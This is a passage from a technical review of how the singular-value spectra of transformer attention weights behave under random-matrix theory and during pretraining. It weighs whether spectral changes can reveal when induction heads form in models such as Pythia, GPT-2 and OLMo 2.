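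The Marchenko-Pastur law assumes independent entries, so it does not hold for the product. The QK matrix has 4.2 million entries, all computed from about half a million random numbers, and entries in the same row share the same query weights. The two factors also compound each other's unevenness, because a direction that W_K stretches more than average may line up with one that W_Q also stretches more than average. This doubles the variance of the squared singular values. The true spectrum has a slightly longer upper tail than a Marchenko-Pastur law with the same mean and variance, which would run from 0.65 to 1.35. Simulations at GPT-2's dimensions in *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* likewise gave a wider spectrum than the law predicts. Comparing a real QK matrix with the law could therefore make a few chance values look learned.

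A histogram of the matrix's entries would not reveal the problem, because it ignores where each entry sits. *Weight Distributions in Transformer Attention Heads* finds that the entries of a random product follow a bell curve almost exactly and concludes that the product structure needs no correction. That is true for the histogram but not for the singular values. *Training Dynamics of Transformer Attention Heads*, which follows Pythia 1.4B through all its checkpoints, acknowledges that QK spectra do not obey the law and leaves a rigorous baseline to future work. Pythia's step-0 checkpoint already provides one, since it contains 384 untrained heads with the actual starting weights, and anyone can run them through the same code as the later checkpoints.

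### When a learned direction becomes visible

Training adds structure to this noise. In the simplest model, the addition is θ u vᵀ, a matrix that reads along one direction v, writes along one direction u and has strength θ. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved when such an addition changes the largest singular value. For Marchenko-Pastur noise and directions chosen independently of it, the largest singular value of a very large matrix is:

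- √((1 + θ²)(c + θ²)) / θ, if θ is greater than c^(1/4)
- 1 + √c, the ordinary bulk edge, if it is not

For a square matrix, c = 1, so the bulk edge is 2, the threshold is 1, and the first formula simplifies to θ + 1/θ. A planted direction of strength 0.9 is below the threshold and leaves the largest singular value at 2. A strength of 1.5 moves it to about 2.17, making it an outlier, which is a singular value above the bulk edge. Even then, the decomposition recovers the direction only roughly. The squared cosine between the true u and the computed one is 1 − 1/θ², which is 0.56 at a strength of 1.5 and 0.89 at 3.

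The threshold is lower for one of Pythia's 128 × 2,048 factors, at a strength of 0.5. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi also give a formula for other kinds of noise. For the random QK matrix above, it gives a threshold of about 1.18, compared with a bulk edge of 1.37. This threshold is only a guide, because the calculation doesn't account for the head's limit of 128 directions.

A direction below the threshold can still have a large effect on what the head does. In a square noise matrix of width 2,048, the noise adds a random amount of about 0.02 to the score for an input pair lying exactly along u and v. A planted direction of strength 0.9 adds 0.9, about 40 times as much. The head could therefore already be responding strongly to the right tokens while its singular values looked random. An attention test on repeated text has an advantage here because the researcher chooses inputs that should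 excite the planted direction, whereas a test based on singular values has to pick it out from all possible directions.

Above the threshold, some summary measures change far more than others. If the largest singular value of an untrained QK matrix in Pythia 1.4B grew from 1.37 to 3 and the rest stayed the same, effective rank would fall from about 126 to 125, while stable rank would fall from 68 to 15.

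### Outliers during training

The theorem assumes that the planted direction is independent of the noise. Gradient descent breaks this assumption because each update depends on the current weights, which depend on their random initial values. In *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026) developed a theory that allows for this dependence. They treat a trained matrix as its initial values plus a sum of updates, and derive a condition for an outlier to leave the bulk. They call the time when this first happens the BBP time, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who described the underlying transition in 2005.

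The picture fitted image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. A few singular values left the bulk over thousands of steps while the bulk stayed where it was, and networks of width 256 behaved much like networks of width 2,048. It did not fit the language models that Lauditi and colleagues trained, where the whole bulk changed shape. These were six-layer GPT-style models with 3 to 24 heads per layer, trained on 4 billion tokens of web text. They suspect the difference is due to the larger number of outputs, because a model that scores some 50,000 possible tokens is updated in many directions at once, while a classifier with ten categories is updated in only a few.

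This weakens the case for using a BBP time to signal that induction heads are forming, but does not rule it out. The language-model spectra come only from before and after training, so a few outliers could have appeared early and later merged into the changing bulk.

An outlier can also vanish in a much simpler system. In *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow*, Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud (2026) solved a linear model that learns a single direction from noisy data. Depending on the strength of the signal and how unevenly the inputs vary, the outlier never appears, appears and stays, or appears and later returns to the bulk. In the last case, the model first learns the direction from inputs with large variation, then noise from the slower directions hides it. If attention heads behaved this way, an outlier could appear and vanish between widely spaced checkpoints.

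### Random-matrix studies of trained transformers

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compared the weight spectra of BERT, Pythia 410M and Llama 8B with the Marchenko-Pastur law. Query, key and value matrices had clear outliers, while attention-output matrices stayed close to random. The outliers carried learned information. Their singular vectors overlapped with the main directions of variation in the layer's inputs, and in BERT and Pythia, removing singular values outside the bulk damaged performance the most. Some of the informative values lay below the bulk, where they would barely affect stable rank.

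Xu's correlations between W_O spectra and induction may be weak partly because training appears to move W_O less from its random state than it moves the other attention matrices.

In the Pythia layer that Staats and colleagues followed through training, the overlap with the inputs had appeared in every matrix type by step 1,000, the first checkpoint they report after the start. Pythia 1B has its first induction heads by the same step. This is weak evidence of a link, because nearly everything in a model changes during its first thousand steps. Staats and colleagues also analysed whole-layer matrices, which in Pythia 410M stack the weights of 16 heads, so an outlier could come from any of those heads.

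*Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* examines individual heads. In the trained GPT-2 small, most QK matrices had a participation ratio close to the random prediction, which is about 55 for a head size of 64. The clearest outliers were in the earliest layers, and in a few heads a power-law tail had replaced the bulk. Larger models departed further from the random prediction. The post also reports that the typical ratio of largest to smallest squared singular value in GPT-2 small is about 4. Two random factors of the same size would give about 5.4, so this figure, taken literally, would mean that trained heads have flatter spectra than chance would produce, and it needs checking. Even so, a head can evidently finish training with a useful function and still have a QK participation ratio close to the random prediction.

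A head's spectrum also depends on the model's architecture. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Learning Dynamics*, tracked query-key spectra during pretraining in standard attention and in two versions of multi-head latent attention, which compresses stored keys and values. The two versions differ in how they handle rotary encoding. The one that shares a single rotary component among all heads kept more than 60 per cent of its normalised rank in every layer, according to NYU Tandon's *Random matrix analysis reveals capacity bottlenecks in transformer multi-head attention*. In standard attention, rank collapsed after five layers. A threshold tuned on one architecture may therefore fail on another, even if both models learn the same induction circuit.

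## What should happen to the spectrum when an induction head forms?

Theory suggests that when an induction head forms, a group of singular values grows well above the rest. The head need not end up with low rank, because matching and copying almost any token takes many directions. Stable rank should fall sharply when the first singular value in the group grows, then climb as others catch up. These predictions come from simplified models and arithmetic, not from measurements on labelled heads.

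### How many directions matching and copying take

Suppose the QK matrix of an induction head compares tokens along k directions with equal singular values, and different tokens point in random directions within them. If the matching token scores 1, the other scores are centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1/√k. Among 1,000 non-matching tokens, the highest score is typically about 0.99 when k is 4, 0.69 when k is 16 and 0.38 when k is 64. Larger singular values can make up for a modest gap between the matching token and the highest-scoring non-matching token, because the softmax turns differences in score into ratios of attention, but when k is 4 there is almost no gap to enlarge.

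Copying similarly requires the OV matrix to have more than one strong direction. With only one, the head always writes the same vector, scaled or reversed, so it cannot raise the logit of whichever token it attends to.

Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2024), in *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers*, proved a strict version of this. The task is to return whichever of several points on a d-dimensional sphere is closest to a query point. A single head can do this to any accuracy if its OV matrix is the identity and its QK matrix is a large multiple of the identity, so that all d singular values are equal. If the heads have a lower rank r, the number needed to reach a relative squared error of ε in high dimensions grows at least as fast as (d/r)^(1/ε). In experiments with standard transformers, full-rank models learned the task easily and low-rank ones did poorly. *Customizing the Inductive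 Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) describes a similar limit for regression from examples in the prompt, which multi-head attention can't solve unless the head size is close to the input dimension.

A language model has an easier problem because it only has to distinguish the tokens in a finite vocabulary, rather than every point on a sphere. Amsel and colleagues cite a proof that a rank of about log N is enough for any sparse attention pattern over N tokens. An induction head therefore needs more than a handful of directions but far fewer than the width of the residual stream. *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) found that the QK products of single heads are not low-rank on average, which is at least compatible with this. However, that average covers heads of every kind, so it does not show how many directions induction heads use.

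### The previous-token head may need fewer

A previous-token head attends to tokens based on their position, and the number of directions it needs depends on how the model represents position. If positions are encoded as sine and cosine waves, stepping back by one position is a rotation within each sine-cosine pair. A head that uses one pair can give a token at distance Δ a score of cos(ω(Δ − 1)), where ω is the wave's frequency. The score peaks at the previous token and again after each full wavelength. Combining a few wavelengths removes the false peaks. Each wave needs two directions, so such a head would have a few large singular values, in pairs.

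If each position has its own unrelated vector, the head must learn a separate link from every position to the one before. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found such links in a two-layer transformer with one head per layer and 32 positions. When they rewrote the first layer's QK matrix so that its rows and columns stood for positions, the large entries lay just below the diagonal, linking each position to the previous one. If all 31 links are equally strong, a matrix of this form has 31 equal singular values. In rotary models, as described above, the preference for the previous token may not appear in the plain QK product. So low rank is not a reliable sign of a previous-token head.

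### A worked example: 16 directions out of 64

Take a head of size 64 whose singular values all start at 1, and let 16 of them grow to 10. The values now add up to 16 × 10 + 48 × 1 = 208. Each large one has a share of 10/208 and each small one a share of 1/208, so the entropy is

H = 16 × (10/208) × ln(20.8) + 48 × (1/208) × ln(208) ≈ 3.57

and the effective rank is exp(3.57), or about 35. The stable rank is (16 × 100 + 48) / 100, or about 16.5. Both began at 64.

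Now let the 64 directions grow to 10 one after another. The last column of the table gives the stable rank of the current matrix minus the starting one, assuming that each direction grows without rotating.

| Directions grown to 10 | Effective rank | Stable rank | Stable rank of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 64 | none yet |
| 1 | 53.3 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 4 | 39.8 | 4.6 | 4 |
| 8 | 35.1 | 8.6 | 8 |
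| 16 | 35.4 | 16.5 | 16 |
| 32 | 43.4 | 32.3 | 32 |
| 48 | 53.4 | 48.2 | 48 |
| 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |

Effective rank falls until about 11 directions have grown, then rises again, so an effective rank of 53 could mean that the head has either one strong direction or 48. Stable rank separates those two cases, but it also drops sharply when the first singular value grows and recovers as others grow too. Only the rank of the change rises throughout. An alarm triggered by a fall in rank would therefore detect the early part of the process and miss the later part, and two checkpoints on either side of the minimum could have the same effective rank.

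The result also depends on whether the 16 directions grow together. If they do, both measures fall steadily to their final values without recovering, but stable rank falls much sooner. When the 16 values have doubled, stable rank has dropped from 64 to 28, while effective rank has only dropped to about 61.

The stable rank of a real untrained head starts at about half the maximum, so it can fall less. Weight decay, which shrinks weights throughout training, can also lower effective rank without any further learning by the head. If it reduced the 48 unused values from 1 to 0.1, effective rank would drop from 35 to 19.

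### Theories in which rank grows step by step

Several theories predict that a network learns one direction at a time. The idea comes from work by Andrew Saxe and colleagues on linear networks, where each path through the network learns one principal component of the data. Olsson and colleagues suggested that such paths might be thought of as circuits, and that induction heads could help connect the study of linear networks with the study of circuits.

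Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, proved a version of this result for attention heads with softmax. They assume that every attention weight matrix is diagonal, that only the attention weights are trained, and that these weights all start at a tiny size α. Each diagonal entry of the QK matrix is then a query weight times a key weight, and the rank is the number of diagonal entries not close to zero.

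Each weight in a pair grows at a rate proportional to the other, so both grow exponentially, at a rate g set by the loss gradient. A pair that starts at size α takes about ln(1/α)/g to reach a size of 1. Suppose α is 0.0001 and two pairs grow at rates 1 and 0.5. When the faster pair reaches 1, the slower one has only reached 0.01, so the head effectively has one direction. If α were 0.1, the slower pair would already be at about 0.32, and the steps would overlap.

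Between steps, the network stays near a saddle point, where the loss is almost flat but not at a minimum. When one pair becomes large, the loss drops quickly, the network moves close to another saddle point, and the remaining pairs continue to grow at new rates. At each stage, the rank of either the QK or the OV matrix of a single head increases by at most one.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues then trained ordinary vision transformers on images and GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, without diagonal weights or tiny starting values. They tracked the stable rank of the change in each product since the start of training, averaged over the heads of a layer. This rank rose gradually, and in the layer they plotted for CIFAR-10 it stayed below 10 over about 80,000 iterations. Smaller starting weights gave lower ranks and clearer steps. They stress that only the change has a low rank, which is consistent with an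 earlier finding that trained transformer weights are not low-rank.

The experiments support gradual growth in rank better than the theorem's claim that rank grows in steps of one. The proof assumes gradient flow, an idealisation of training with infinitely small steps, while the networks were mostly trained with Adam. The proof can also fail for losses such as cross-entropy, under which weights may keep growing instead of settling. The larger problem for detecting circuits is that each curve is an average for a whole layer, so it does not show whether one head's change from initialisation gained rank as it became an induction head. Anyone with a model's step-0 checkpoint could compute the same quantity for each head. The change can have a rank of up to twice the head size, because it is the difference of two products that each have a rank of at most the head size.

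Whether steps appear at all may depend on the optimiser. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes how heads in linear attention, which omits the softmax, become active one at a time, each learning the strongest remaining direction in the data. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), this order disappears under a simplified form of Muon, an optimiser that makes each update about equally strong in all directions. A rank signature calibrated on models trained with Adam might not carry over to models trained with Muon.

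Chen and Luo (2025), in *From Condensation to Rank Collapse*, analysed a one-layer transformer that sorts sequences into two classes and starts with very small weights. They predict that its query and key matrices, when divided by their overall size, approach a low-rank matrix by the end of training. While the weights are small, attention is nearly uniform, so training mainly changes the value and feed-forward weights, and the rows of the value matrix line up along a single direction. The query and key matrices hardly change until later.

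This is consistent with the argument that an induction head needs many directions. In their early stage, only the difference between the two classes' average inputs matters, and one direction can represent it, whereas an induction head must recognise thousands of tokens. The difference shows that small starting weights alone do not determine a head's final rank.

### Theories in which induction is learned in stages

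Proofs about induction itself also show that training proceeds in stages, but most of these are stages in what the network does. The proofs do not predict that a matrix gains one direction at a time.

Muşat and colleagues studied a network that sees N item-label pairs, then one of the items again, and must return that item's label. They simplified the two-layer transformer to make a proof possible. Each layer has one merged QK matrix and no value matrix, and it places its attention output beside the existing vector instead of adding the two. All weights start at zero, and the data have no preferred direction. They proved that, under these conditions, each block of the weight matrices remains zero, a multiple of the identity, or a combination of the identity and a fixed matrix that swaps the two halves of a vector, so nineteen numbers describe the whole network, whatever its size.

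In training, only three of these numbers became large:

- γ makes the output layer return the label that the second layer retrieves.
- β makes the second layer match the repeated item to the item stored with each label.
- α makes each label attend to the item just before it, as a previous-token head does.

When only these three are trainable, and under further assumptions about the inputs, they always emerge in the order γ, β, α. The time γ takes to emerge is proportional to N, while the times for β and α are proportional to N². Until α grows, the first layer provides only a weak signal of the right item, but this is enough for β to start growing.

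The spectrum follows from the proof. If items have D dimensions, the second layer's QK matrix is 4D × 4D and contains an identity block of size D multiplied by β, so all D singular values in that block grow together. If the other blocks are zero, effective rank and stable rank both equal D as soon as β is positive, and they stay at D as β grows because neither depends on scale. The largest singular value would therefore rise from zero as the induction head formed, with no change in rank. With random starting weights, a quarter of the singular values, the same proportion as 16 out of 64, would rise above the noise together, and rank would fall without recovering later.

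The quadratic delay does not match language models, in which induction heads form in fewer training steps when the context is longer, according to the formula of Aoyama and colleagues. The difference may arise because Muşat and colleagues train only on the answer to the final item. A language model learns from every token, so a longer context gives it more examples per step.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Induction Heads*, proved that a two-layer network learns a generalised form of induction in three phases, on sequences where each token depends on several earlier ones. First the feed-forward layer finds which earlier positions matter, then each head in the first attention layer concentrates on one of them, and finally the second attention layer sharpens its comparison. These phases describe only changes in what the network computes. The first-layer heads use one trainable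 number for each distance between tokens instead of a QK matrix, so the theory makes no prediction about that layer's QK spectrum.

The order is also the reverse of Muşat's, in which the second layer starts to match before the first has learned to look back. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal note in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) that earlier analyses, including Chen and colleagues', typically optimise the network in stages, so the staging may partly determine the order. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a previous-token head's spectrum must change before an induction head's.

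To study what happens once matching has begun, Gonon and colleagues fixed the first layer as a perfect previous-token head and trained only the second layer's merged QK matrix. If the loss goes to zero and several technical conditions hold, the matrix keeps growing in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, while its direction settles. All its singular values then grow by nearly the same factor, so attention becomes sharper but effective rank and stable rank stop changing. They could not always confirm the predicted direction experimentally within the available training time, and they leave open what happens when W_Q and W_K are trained separately, as in real models. Training might then favour a small sum of singular values, which tends to produce a lower rank.

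A single stage can add many directions at once. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) trained one-layer transformers on sequences where the next token depends on three groups of earlier positions, some more influential than others. All three heads first attended to the most influential group. One head then moved to the second group, and another later moved to the third. In the QK matrix they construct for attending a fixed distance back, every position contributes its own direction, so learning one pattern adds as many directions as there are positions. Their results also suggest that several heads' spectra could change together before the heads take on separate roles.

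A model's loss can fall suddenly without a sudden change in any one head. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) fixed chosen activations throughout training and traced the drop to three interacting subcircuits. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), cites their work to show that many heads can develop induction gradually, with contributions that add up to a sharp change in the whole model. A detector tuned to abrupt jumps in single heads could miss this gradual development. The review also cautions that nobody has fully established the link between saddle points and head specialisation in realistic transformers.

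### One spectrum, different functions

Even a perfectly measured spectrum does not identify what a head does, because it leaves out the directions the head reads from and writes to. Rotating the residual stream consistently throughout a model does not change the model's behaviour, provided the normalisation layers are adjusted to match. But rotating only the directions that one head reads from or writes to can completely change that head's function without changing its spectrum.

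Reversing the sign of an OV matrix that copies every token makes it suppress every token but leaves its singular values unchanged. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) reports that the heads of trained attention models divide into a positive and a negative group. Some heads in large models attend like induction heads but lower the copied token's logit, and these could have the same OV spectrum as true induction heads.

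In the second-layer QK matrix of Muşat and colleagues' network, the number β multiplies an identity block that compares the current item with the item retrieved by the first layer, which produces induction. Another of the 19 numbers multiplies an identity block that compares the current item with each position's own item, which produces a duplicate-token head. Moving the same strength from the first block to the second changes the head's function but none of its singular values. The OLMoE heads that switched from induction to duplicate-token attention could therefore have kept the same QK spectrum. A head in Yüksel and colleagues' construction can also switch from one group of positions to another of the same size without changing its spectrum.

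A spectrum can rule out some functions. For example, a head whose OV matrix has one strong direction and 63 negligible ones cannot copy arbitrary tokens. A weight-only method must also use the singular vectors to distinguish functions that need the same number of directions. Composition scores do this by comparing what one head writes with what a later head reads.

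## What do attention weight spectra do during language-model pretraining?

In the language models studied so far, attention weight spectra change fastest early in training, during a period when induction heads also form. But the change affects most heads in a model, including some that cannot perform induction, and similar changes occur outside the attention layers. None of the studies scored heads for induction at the checkpoints where they measured spectra, so timing is the only link between the spectral change and the formation of induction heads.

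### An early fall and a partial recovery

The most detailed record is *Training Dynamics of Transformer Attention Heads*, an unfinished draft post that tracks the QK matrices of all 384 heads in Pythia 1.4B across 154 checkpoints. In most heads, stable rank drops suddenly early in training, reaches its minimum before step 20,000, then rises slowly and levels off. The size and speed of the drop vary widely, even within a layer. In layer 0, for example, the stable rank of head 8 never recovers, while that of a few heads with high stable rank declines slightly again at the end.

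The squared singular values of four example heads explain this curve. Almost immediately, one singular value dominates in each head. Others then grow, and the spectrum flattens. Later it narrows again, to a different final shape in each head. The first two stages match the worked example above, in which directions grew one after another, so the Pythia curves are consistent with gradual growth in rank. The post does not measure the rank of each head's change since step 0, which would be a more direct test.

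The early fall cannot be specific to induction. The post describes it most fully in layer 0, where none of the 16 heads can be a standard induction head because there is no earlier attention layer. The pattern also holds for most of the 384 heads, whereas the induction circuits that Xu found in other models had three to six heads. Even if every head in such a circuit showed the pattern, the circuit would make up at most about 3 per cent of the heads that show it.

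The differences between heads might be more informative. Some heads stay near their starting values for much of training and then change rapidly. The distribution of a QK matrix's entries also departs from a bell curve in sharp jumps, at different steps in different heads. The author suggests that these jumps reflect abrupt changes in the model's capacity. The author also grouped heads by the shape of their whole training curves and found two types, but left open whether the types correspond to different functions.

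A turning point in stable rank can also come from two singular values. In head 0 of layer 12, the largest squared singular value peaked around step 30,000 and began to fall while the second kept rising. When the two came close, the largest began to rise again and the second began to fall. The two singular directions may have swapped order, or they may have kept their order as their values moved apart again. The singular vectors would be needed to tell which happened. Stable rank and spectral entropy changed direction at about the same time, long after induction heads form in Pythia.

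At least one measure of rank falls gradually instead of dropping suddenly. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* trained a 125-million-parameter OPT model on 100 million words and counted how many singular values make up 99 per cent of the energy in each layer's query, key, value and output matrices. The count started at 590 to 592 out of 768, about the same as for a random square matrix, and declined steadily to between 550 and 575 by step 30,000.

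The choice of measure could explain much of the difference. Suppose a matrix has 768 equal singular values and one of them triples. Stable rank falls from 768 to 86, but the number of values needed for 99 per cent of the energy stays at 761. That number therefore doesn't reflect the kind of change that dominates early training in Pythia 1.4B. The learning rate may matter too, since the listed warm-up, during which it rises to its peak, lasts 32,000 steps, longer than the period the researchers analysed.

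The same study also tracked the condition number, which is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. In some layers it spiked to between 100,000 and a million during the first 10,000 steps, then settled by step 15,000. These spikes would be poor signs that a circuit is forming, because a random square matrix already has a smallest singular value close to zero, and a tiny change in that value can multiply the condition number many times over.

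### The shape of the spectrum settles before the weights do

In *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two GPT-2 models (124 and 355 million parameters) and two LLaMA models (0.5 and 2 billion). They divided each weight matrix's singular values by their sum, giving the shares used to calculate effective rank. In all four models, the shares came close to their final values long before the weights did.

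In the smaller GPT-2 model, the step-to-step change in the shares peaked at about 0.01 and settled near 0.0001 after about step 1,000. The validation loss fell from about 10 to about 4 over those 1,000 steps, then fell slowly. This model trained on about 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step, for which the formula of Aoyama and colleagues puts the onset of induction near step 770. The spectrum was therefore still changing quickly when induction heads should have begun to form, but so was nearly everything else in the model, as the fall in loss shows.

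Zhang and colleagues explain the settling without reference to any circuit. Weights tend to grow during training, and an update of a given size changes the proportions of a large matrix less than those of a small one. They proved that the change in the shares eventually falls below a bound proportional to

η / ‖W‖

where η is the learning rate and ‖W‖ is the size of the weight matrix. The proof covers a transformer with one layer and one head, trained by plain gradient descent, and assumes that the weights never stop growing.

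The larger models behaved roughly as the bound predicts. When the learning rate dropped tenfold at steps 10,200 and 15,300, the shares immediately began changing more slowly. Weight decay, which limits the growth of the weights, kept the shares changing faster in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, which ended with a lower loss than the one trained without weight decay. A spectrum that has stopped changing therefore does not show that the model has finished building a mechanism, because updates may only have become small relative to the weights.

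Zhang and colleagues found that the spectrum settles by step 1,000, using cosine similarity to compare each spectrum with the final one. In the Pythia record, stable rank keeps changing for tens of thousands of steps. These results can be consistent because cosine similarity can stay high while the few largest singular values are still changing. For example, if one of 768 equal singular values triples, the cosine similarity between the old and new spectra is still 0.997, but stable rank falls by almost 90 per cent.

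Other studies also report early settling, but on a coarser timescale. In *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026) removed the MLP layers from small language models to see what those layers contribute. Their models had 6 to 87 million parameters in total and trained on up to 105 billion tokens. They tracked the stable rank of each type of weight matrix, averaged over layers. For the query and key matrices, this average settled within the first quarter of training in every model, with or without MLP layers.

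The milestone checkpoints that Ndubuaku and colleagues released are a quarter of a run apart, or about 25,000 steps in their longest runs. According to the formula, induction begins near step 500. If they used only these checkpoints, the query and key spectra had already settled by the first measurement after the start, and the study can't show the order of events before that.

The output matrices behaved differently. In the attention-only models, the stable rank of W_O rose while the learning rate was constant and fell only when the learning rate decayed at the end. In models with MLP layers, the rise appeared instead in the matrix that writes the MLP's output into the residual stream. Ndubuaku and colleagues conclude that a model learns early where to move information from, but keeps adding to the content it can write. This fits with induction appearing early, since induction depends on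 attending to the right place, but their averages cover every head in a layer and so don't isolate induction heads.

*Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) tracks the attention output matrices of five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. It measures their effective rank, using Roy and Vetterli's formula, as a proportion of the available dimensions. This proportion settled early in the larger models but kept falling throughout training in the smaller ones, mainly in the later layers.

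They also compared each layer's outputs on a batch of text with its outputs at the end of training. A fifth of the way through training, the similarity for attention layers had reached about 0.7 in the largest model, but only about 0.5 in the two smallest. Within a model, attention layers that ended with a high effective rank tended to have outputs that settled early. The correlation was 0.73 in the largest model and 1.00 in the smallest, which has only six layers.

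The exact levels of effective rank are uncertain. Diehl Martinez and colleagues counted a layer as high-rank if it reached 95 per cent of the maximum, but a whole layer's output matrix in Pythia is square, and a square matrix of independent random numbers reaches only about 80 per cent. They may have normalised the values differently or analysed narrower matrices than their description suggests. They report no break in effective rank at steps 512, 1,000 and 3,000, their checkpoints near the formation of induction heads.

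### The optimiser sets the level

Ndubuaku and colleagues trained their models with two optimisers: AdamW, a standard choice for language models, and Muon. Muon kept the stable rank of the query and key matrices, a measure of how flat their spectra are, two to three times higher than AdamW did, in models with and without MLP layers. The value matrices had about the same stable rank under both optimisers. Despite the difference in query and key spectra, the attention-only models trained with Muon and AdamW differed in loss by only about 0.002 nats at 30 billion tokens.

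The spectra stay flatter under Muon partly because it limits each update. A single step can change any singular value by at most about the learning rate. But at the rate of 0.02 used for the attention-only models, 500 steps could still change a singular value by about 10. Ndubuaku and colleagues point out that the limit alone does not explain the flatter spectra.

Muon also affects how fast spectra change. In the smaller GPT-2 model of Zhang and colleagues, the initial burst occurred with both Muon and Adam. Afterwards, the shares of the singular values changed about a tenth as much per step with Muon as with Adam. A detector would therefore need separate thresholds for each optimiser, both for stable rank and for its rate of change.

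Some models also use QK-normalisation, which weakens the link between singular values and attention. It divides a head's queries and keys by their own size before comparing them, so doubling every entry of W_Q has essentially no effect on attention. In these models, a rise in the largest singular value need not make a head attend more sharply, so one of the signs that theory predicts for a forming induction head could be missing. Both the attention-only models and the OLMo 2 models discussed next use QK-normalisation.

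### Changes long after induction heads form

Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) found in *Diffract* that the spectra of individual heads become more complicated late in training. They trained OLMo 2 1B from scratch on 20, 100 and 400 billion tokens, then examined each head's query weights. After 20 billion tokens, the spectra had begun to form a power-law tail. After 100 billion or more, they had outliers and several narrow peaks, and neither the Marchenko-Pastur law nor a power law described them well. The spectra of larger OLMo 2 models trained on 4 and 5 trillion tokens had similar peaks.

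The largest singular values and the overall size of the weights also peaked around 100 billion tokens, where a substantial number of matrices had a much lower effective rank than the rest. However, each token budget was a separate run with its own learning-rate schedule, so these figures do not follow one model through time. The spectra also leave out the key weights, so the QK products could look different.

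The peaks appear far too late to mark the formation of induction heads, which are present in Pythia 1B by about 2 billion tokens. They could reflect later changes in what heads do, such as the spread of attention sinks that Xu observed in an earlier OLMo model. Borodin and colleagues did not compare the peaks with any such change, and suggest instead that the complex spectra help a model adapt quickly to new kinds of text.

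An older analysis of Pythia, *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023) by the AI-safety company Conjecture, also found outliers that developed late. It covers models with 19 million to 1.3 billion parameters at intervals of 1,000 steps. In some layers, the combined query, key and value weights developed outlying singular values that continued to grow late in training. The affected layers varied between models. The attention output matrices stayed close to random.

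The MLP weights changed differently. Their spectra took on a power-law shape by step 1,000, the first checkpoint after the start, and changed little afterwards. Induction heads appear in Pythia over the same 1,000 steps, but the MLP weights are not part of an attention head, so a large spectral change during that period is weak evidence that a particular attention circuit is forming.

A model can also learn without any important change in its spectra. Borodin and colleagues further trained already trained OLMo 2 models on mathematics, instructions, code or ordinary text. The singular vectors changed, but the singular values hardly did. To check whether the small changes in the values mattered, the team restored the original singular values and kept the new vectors. The models performed as well as before.

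The models had therefore become better at mathematics through changes in direction alone, so a model can gain a new ability without any change that an alarm based on singular values could detect. The experiment doesn't show that induction heads could form early in training without changing the spectrum, because the learning rate in this phase started at a tenth of the pretraining peak and fell to zero.

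Conjecture likewise found that the directions of singular vectors keep changing after the shape of the spectrum has formed. Its researchers listed the tokens most closely associated with the leading singular vectors of the MLP and OV matrices at each checkpoint. These lists resembled the final ones only very late in training.

### How the timings compare with induction

The table lists the spectral changes alongside the step at which Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts that induction heads will begin to form. Pythia 1B had its first induction heads by step 1,000. For models outside the Pythia family, the onset is only an estimate based on batch size and context length.

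| Study | Weights measured | Timing of the spectral change | Expected onset of induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Training Dynamics of Transformer Attention Heads* | QK matrix of each head, Pythia 1.4B | Sudden early fall, with most minima before step 20,000 | Step 400 |
| Conjecture | Query, key and value weights of each layer, Pythia | Outliers grow throughout training in some layers | Step 400 |
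| Diehl Martinez and colleagues | Attention output weights, Pythia | Settles early in larger models, keeps falling in smaller ones | Step 400 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Whole weight matrices, GPT-2 small | Fast change until about step 1,000 | Step 770 |
| Ndubuaku and colleagues | Query and key weights averaged over layers, attention-only models | Settled by a quarter of training, or step 25,000 in the longest runs | Step 500 |
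| *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* | Attention weights of each layer, OPT | Steady fall to step 30,000 | Step 3,000 |
| Borodin and colleagues | Query weights of each head, OLMo 2 1B | Several peaks by 100 billion tokens, or about step 48,000 | Step 330 |

Only the early fall of stable rank in Pythia 1.4B and the fast phase in GPT-2 small plausibly overlap with the formation of induction heads. The evidence from GPT-2 small is more precise, because the fast phase has an approximate end point to compare with the expected onset of induction. For Pythia 1.4B, the post reports when each head's stable rank reaches its minimum but not when it starts to fall, which would be the more relevant time to compare. The slow recovery in Pythia, the continued growth of outliers and the peaks in OLMo 2 all come much later.

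The OPT run is a possible counterexample. Its researchers found that the sizes of the attention matrices began to differ between layers at steps 4,000 to 6,000, around when many of the model's preferences between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences took shape. Induction heads may have formed at a similar point, since the formula predicts them from step 3,000 without accounting for the very slow warm-up. Yet the researchers describe the fall in rank as continuous and uniform across layers, though they did not test for induction and their measure of rank is insensitive to growth in a few directions.

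### How a layer's spectrum can hide one head

Most of these measurements combine many heads, and a change in one head has little effect on an average. If one head's stable rank falls from 68 to 15 in a layer of 16 heads, and the others stay at 68, the average falls only to about 65. Stable rank varies between heads in Pythia 1.4B by far more than that.

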